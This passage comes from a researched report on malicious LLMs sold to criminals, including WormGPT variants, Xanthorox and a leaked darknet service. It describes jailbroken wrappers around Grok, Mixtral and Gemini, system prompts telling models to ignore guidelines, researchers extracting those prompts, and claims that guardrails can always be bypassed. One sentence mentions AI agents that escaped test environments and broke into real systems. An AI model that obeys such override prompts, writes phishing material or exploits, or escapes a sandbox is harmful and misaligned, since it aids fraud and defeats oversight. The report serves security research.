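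The underground tools also had more mundane problems. Telegram limits message length, and some bots lost the conversation history after every reply, which makes it almost impossible to fix a program step by step. DarkGPT refused to write an exploit on ethical grounds. A version of WormGPT wrote the easier exploit on its fourth attempt but, in one run, refused to help with the harder one.

### Why not use an ordinary chatbot?

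One objection to the alarm about malicious LLMs is that criminals could get the same help, or better, from ordinary chatbots. Forescout's comparison supports this for exploit code. The evidence for phishing emails is less direct, because none of these trials compared emails from a malicious LLM with emails from a mainstream one.

The nearest evidence is Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam*. Its reporters worked with Fred Heiding, a Harvard researcher, to send nine phishing emails written by mainstream chatbots to 108 older American volunteers. About 11 per cent clicked. Emails from Meta AI, Grok and Claude drew clicks, but those from ChatGPT and DeepSeek drew none. According to MediaPost, the reporters had picked the nine most promising emails from several dozen, as a criminal group might. They warned, in the report as reprinted by Carrier Management (2025), that the results don't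 rank the chatbots' power to deceive. The test didn't include a criminal tool either, but it shows that a fraudster can get a usable phishing email without one.

The usual reply is that a criminal service saves its customers trouble. A GhostGPT buyer doesn't have to find a jailbreak or install a model, and Abnormal Security thought this convenience was a large part of the appeal. Rapid7 similarly describes most FraudGPT buyers as people who want help with routine fraud work, such as fake web pages and scam scripts, rather than complex malware. Such customers might reasonably pay for a tool no more capable than ChatGPT.

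How much trouble a criminal chatbot saves depends on how often mainstream chatbots refuse. MediaPost reports that most of the chatbots in the Reuters test refused when the intention to defraud was clear, yet the reporters still got dozens of emails. Heiding said of the guardrails, "You can always bypass these things." Forescout's researchers, who presented themselves as security professionals, met few refusals in 2025. A buyer therefore saves little trouble and risks paying a scammer or getting a bot that forgets every message.

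When Forescout repeated its tests in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-codex refused both exploit tasks, although an earlier OpenAI model had completed them with human help. Forescout thought stricter models might leave some room for underground services, particularly among fraudsters who can pay for convenience. It found no new underground model convincing enough to test. One candidate was Xanthorox, which Trend Micro had examined separately. Its seller wanted $2,800 for a one-month trial and could not point to any reviews.

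### Do the tools lower the skill needed for crime?

Unit 42 says malicious LLMs have made cybercrime available to almost anyone who can write a prompt. Piazza told CyberScoop that a beginner doesn't need to know the technical term for moving through a network, because they can ask the tool in plain language and get a script.

This is plausible for writing. Someone with poor English can get a fluent email in seconds, though an ordinary chatbot offers the same help. The benefit is less certain for code. A beginner can now get a script that once required some programming knowledge, but may be unable to tell whether it works or fix it when it doesn't. Even in the successful runs of 2025, Forescout's researchers had to interpret errors, correct commands and steer the models away from bad approaches. They also noticed that wrong answers sounded confident, which is most likely to mislead the people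 who depend on the models.

Much of that difficulty had gone a year later, at least with the best mainstream models. In 2026 Forescout gave eight of them access to a computer's command line and let them work alone from simple prompts. All eight found both flaws, four wrote the easier exploit, and two, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, also wrote the harder one. Claude Opus 4.6 also found a previously unknown flaw in a real network program that Forescout's staff had missed when they examined the program by hand. Piazza's description of generative AI as "a complicated copy/paste capability" now looks too dismissive. The evidence that AI lowers the skill barrier is much stronger than it was, but it comes from mainstream models.

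None of these trials measured novices' progress, so they don't provide the evidence that Lakshmanan's claim about novices lacked. Security researchers chose the requests and knew what a useful answer looked like. A proper test would give three groups of beginners the same task, one with a malicious LLM, one with an ordinary chatbot and one with only a search engine, and record how far each group got and how long it took.

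## Which models ran underneath and what criminals used in attacks

Sellers of malicious LLMs often claim to have built their own models, and the researchers who tried the tools usually couldn't verify this. The claim matters because the underlying model largely limits what a chatbot can do, and because a company that catches someone reselling its model can close the account.

### Three ways to build a malicious LLM

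A seller can train a new model, fine-tune one that anyone can download, or put a wrapper around one that another company runs.

| Method | What the seller needs | Who can cut the product off |
|---|---|---|
| Train a new model | Huge amounts of text, a lot of computing power and the skill to use both | Whoever rents out the servers |
| Fine-tune an open model | A free model, chosen training material and much less computing power | Whoever rents out the servers |
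| Wrap another company's model | An account with that company and a set of instructions | The company that runs the model |

In practice the methods overlap. A seller can download an open model and change only the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before the user's first message. That takes little more work than building a wrapper, but the model's maker never sees the requests.

The original WormGPT was probably a fine-tuned model, if Kelley was right that it was based on GPT-J and trained on malware material. Simonovich (2025), in *Cato CTRL Threat Research*, states the link to GPT-J as fact and describes GPT-J as similar in design to GPT-3, with six billion parameters. The Decoder's *Cybercriminals are upgrading WormGPT with new AI models* also repeats the link, but neither source describes a test of the 2023 product, so they add little evidence. Taken literally, the seller's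 parting description of WormGPT as an unrestricted ChatGPT would make it a wrapper. GPT-J is still the better guess, but nobody outside the project seems to have confirmed it.

### Two later products called WormGPT

There is more evidence about two later products that reused the name. An account called "xzin0vich" announced one on BreachForums on 26 October 2024, and its Telegram channel had about 7,500 members. An account called "keanu" advertised the other on 25 February 2025. Simonovich, a researcher at the network security company Cato Networks, got access to both through Telegram. Each bot wrote a phishing email and a script to collect login details from a Windows 11 computer.

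Simonovich then got the bots to reveal which models they ran on. The keanu bot answered that it ran on xAI's Grok, and within days Simonovich also had its system prompt. A few days later, the seller had changed the prompt to try to stop the bot from revealing its instructions. Simonovich concluded that the product appeared to be a wrapper that used Grok through xAI's API.

A chatbot's answer about its own identity is weak evidence, because models sometimes give the wrong name and a seller can put any name in the prompt. But keanu had no obvious reason to plant Grok's name, because buyers would presumably pay less for a product they knew to be a wrapper. The new prompt also suggests that keanu wanted to keep the instructions secret.

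The evidence for the xzin0vich bot is somewhat better. Its system prompt mentioned Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral AI, and told the bot to answer in "WormGPT mode" instead, which would be an odd instruction for any other model. The bot also gave technical details that match Mixtral's design, including the number of "experts", or specialised parts of the network, that handle each piece of text. But a model can't inspect its own structure, so it may have been repeating these details from its training text.

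Simonovich claimed "high confidence" only for Mixtral. The Cato post also suggests that xzin0vich had probably fine-tuned the model on criminal material, but offers no separate evidence. The system prompt alone could explain the bot's behaviour.

CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral* was more cautious about both products, using the word "likely". Neither xAI nor Mistral had replied to CyberScoop's questions before publication. Mistral may have had nothing to check, since xzin0vich could have run a downloaded copy of Mixtral. CyberScoop gave the tools' prices as about €550 a year and up to €5,000 for a private set-up. Simonovich's post gives those figures for the original WormGPT, so CyberScoop may have attached them to the wrong products.

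### Xanthorox

Xanthorox is the clearest case because researchers tested it and Google then searched its own records for it. Its creator announced it on a private Telegram channel in October 2024 and began advertising it on darknet forums in February 2025. In April 2025 SlashNext, the company that had publicised WormGPT, described Xanthorox as five custom models on private servers.

*The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*, a Trend Micro review by Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo, describes much the same claims from Xanthorox's creator. Xanthorox supposedly used custom-built models on dedicated servers, with no help from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and so kept customers' requests private. The web version cost $300 a month in cryptocurrency. For $2,500 a year, customers also got custom fine-tuning and round-the-clock support.

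Despite its reputation, Xanthorox was easy to find. It had an official website, documentation on GitHub and video tutorials on YouTube, and its creator answered emails. The creator insisted it was for security research and threatened to ban anyone who used it for phishing.

#### Trend Micro's trial

The reviewers asked Xanthorox for a Windows program that runs an encrypted payload and a tool for disguising JavaScript. Both came with clear comments and instructions. The reviewers judged the code effective but don't describe testing it against security software. They also write that mainstream chatbots refuse all such requests, which is hard to reconcile with the few refusals Forescout encountered in early 2025.

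Xanthorox was much less useful as a source of information. Its internet access switch only produced an error message, so customers couldn't use the tool to research a target or summarise a criminal forum. It had no information about fairly recent software flaws. It couldn't supply stolen card numbers or passwords, though it offered code for sorting through data from two well-known password stealers. It answered in the character of a flirtatious woman, and the reviewers couldn't see how this would help anyone commit a crime.

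The trial also left two capabilities untested. The reviewers didn't ask for phishing sites because their account could have been closed under the rules, yet they wrote that they knew Xanthorox could make them. They also couldn't test Agentex, a version that supposedly turned a request for ransomware into a finished program, and had only a demonstration video of it. The trial therefore supports the claim that Xanthorox wrote competent code for early versions of an attack tool, but not the creator's more alarming claim that it could produce ransomware on demand.

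#### How the Gemini connection came out

The first clue was the system prompt, which the chatbot printed whenever the reviewers asked for it. Much of it consisted of instructions to ignore guidelines and moral limits. Someone with a custom model would have little need for such instructions, and free uncensored models were already available to download. The chatbot's description of its fine-tuning was also mostly about removing restrictions and maintaining the character.

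When the reviewers asked Xanthorox about its underlying model, it repeatedly answered Gemini Pro, which runs only on Google's servers. They inferred version 1.0 because its answers gave a limit of 72,000 tokens, or fragments of text, at a time. They don't explain why that number points to version 1.0, and their source for it was the chatbot itself. They also said Xanthorox might use several models.

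Google confirmed to Trend Micro that Xanthorox "was accessing our models in clear violation" of its rules. This is better evidence than anything in the Cato study, because Google could check its own records instead of relying on the chatbot's output.

On 12 February, the day The Hacker News ran its story about state-backed hackers using Gemini, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that Xanthorox ran on several third-party and commercial AI products, including Gemini. Xanthorox's creator had combined them with open-source programs such as Open WebUI, a ready-made chat interface, and Hexstrike AI, which connects models to hacking tools. Google disabled the accounts and projects it had identified. It did not name the other commercial products or confirm the version of Gemini that the reviewers had inferred.

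SlashNext's description of custom models on private servers therefore matches the advertising more closely than the product. Customers also didn't get the privacy they paid for, since at least some of their requests went to Google.

Xanthorox's reliance on Google may also explain why it was so limited. Sancho and colleagues argue that anyone reselling a jailbroken model has to restrict what customers do with it, because explicit requests and visits to criminal websites make the service easier for the provider to detect. The ban on phishing sites may have served the same purpose. The researchers thought criminals would keep using commercial models anyway, since models they could host themselves still weren't as good.

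### Leaked code from a darknet service

Researchers had even more direct evidence about another service because its source code had leaked. Experts from the Russian security company Positive Technologies and the AI Talent Hub at ITMO University examined the code for a study published in December 2026. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) reports that they found an open Mistral model that based its answers on public articles about cybersecurity. The system prompt instructed it to act as an AI without restrictions.

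The seller had advertised automatic port scanning, which looks for ways into a computer over a network, and viruses that rewrite their own code, but neither feature existed. About 200 of more than 4,000 registered users had paid for access. This figure is more believable than most sales figures in this trade because it doesn't come from an advertisement.

Kommersant put the price of such services at $60 to $700. Vedomosti's *В даркнете начали продавать нейросети под видом специального ИИ для взломов* (2026), published the same day, cited experts, apparently the Positive Technologies and ITMO researchers, who said that buyers were overpaying for ordinary, safe models. CNews' *Начинающим злоумышленникам продают обычные нейросети под видом хакерского ПО* (2026) gave the usual price of an AI subscription as $20 to $50 a month. Kommersant doesn't say how much access a darknet buyer got, so the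 exact mark-up is unclear. But anyone could have downloaded an open Mistral model for free, and a model falsely sold as unrestricted may still refuse a request.

### What attackers used

Meanwhile, investigators were finding more AI in real attacks, and the tools they could identify were often mainstream ones. The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes a group of criminals who planned to attack many targets with a zero-day exploit, which uses a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The exploit let an attacker with a valid username and password skip the second login check in a popular open-source administration tool. Google alerted the maker and thinks it may have stopped the criminals before they used the exploit.

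Google had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped to find the flaw and write the exploit. The script was full of explanatory comments, followed textbook formatting and included a severity score that the model had apparently invented. CrowdStrike used the same kind of evidence for PhantomRaven. Such features are good evidence that an LLM wrote the script, but weaker evidence that one found the flaw. To support the second claim, Google pointed to the type of flaw, a faulty assumption about whom the software should trust, which LLMs are better at spotting than conventional scanners. Google did not believe that the criminals had used Gemini, and it didn't name another model or a criminal chatbot.

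Google Threat Intelligence Group found traces of Lovable AI, a commercial service that builds websites and apps from written requests, in COINBAIT, a phishing kit that imitated a cryptocurrency exchange. It linked some of the kit's activity to a group that steals for money. Some malware contacts a model while it is running. The x47.c botnet, a network of hijacked Windows computers, uses Grok to choose from a list of preset actions (Arghire, 2026, *New x47.c Windows Botnet Weaponizes xAI Grok, AI API Draining*). TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026) describes a program that queries DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini before it acts and can keep going if one is unavailable.

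State-linked hackers have used LLMs in attacks too. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that hackers with suspected links to Russia had sent Ukrainian organisations malware padded with harmless LLM-written code, apparently to hide what the malware did. One of these programs checked the computer's daylight saving setting in 32 places.

The most direct evidence of which AI tools attackers choose comes from their own computers. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analyses prompts that the security company Cisco Talos collected from attackers' machines, which were running mainstream products such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes a more ambitious operation, in which one person used 12 AI agents to target organisations, including Taiwan's emergency services, in 11 countries.

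Positive Technologies and ITMO gathered 55 documented cases of AI in cyberattacks. In five of them, models acted with little or no human help. Kommersant notes that these five include legal searches for software flaws and tests in which AI agents escaped the test environment and broke into real systems, so the figure of five is not a count of crimes.

#### Attacks with branded tools

Google's May report doesn't tie any attack to WormGPT, Xanthorox or a similar product. Neither Netenrich nor Unit 42 had linked the tools they publicised to an attack.

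Someone may still have used a branded tool successfully, because a wrapper makes its customers hard to see. The company that runs the model sees requests from the seller's account, not from each customer. Code that a criminal gets through Xanthorox may look just like code straight from Gemini. To prove the connection, investigators would probably need the attacker's computer, the seller's records or a confession. Prompt logs like those Talos collected could help, since they come from the attacker's end.

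Criminals have other ways to access mainstream models. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a black market in stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a paid AI account. By May, it was seeing attackers pool accounts for Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's models and open new accounts with automated tools. Someone who can get a stolen key or a shared account has less reason to pay $300 a month for Xanthorox.

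### Why the results of 2023 go out of date

A seller can replace the model inside a wrapper without rebuilding the rest of the product. When a company releases a better model, the seller can switch to it, and customers may get better answers the same day. The seller doesn't need to learn anything more about AI or hacking. If WormGPT really was a fine-tuned copy of GPT-J, its author would have had to move to a new model and repeat the training to get the same kind of improvement.

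The weak results of 2023 are therefore a poor guide to what a product sold in 2026 can do. If its jailbreak worked, a wrapper around one of the models that later wrote Forescout's harder exploit might succeed where the services in Lin and colleagues' study failed. Sellers who use open models benefit from this progress too. The Positive Technologies and ITMO researchers estimated that open models match closed ones on hacking tasks after 5 to 13 months.

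A better model doesn't always make a better criminal product. It may refuse requests that the old one accepted, as OpenAI's GPT-5.3-codex did in Forescout's tests, and the seller then needs a new jailbreak. A seller may also keep an old or cheap model if customers can't tell the difference. Customers of the leaked Mistral service paid for summaries of articles they could have read for free.
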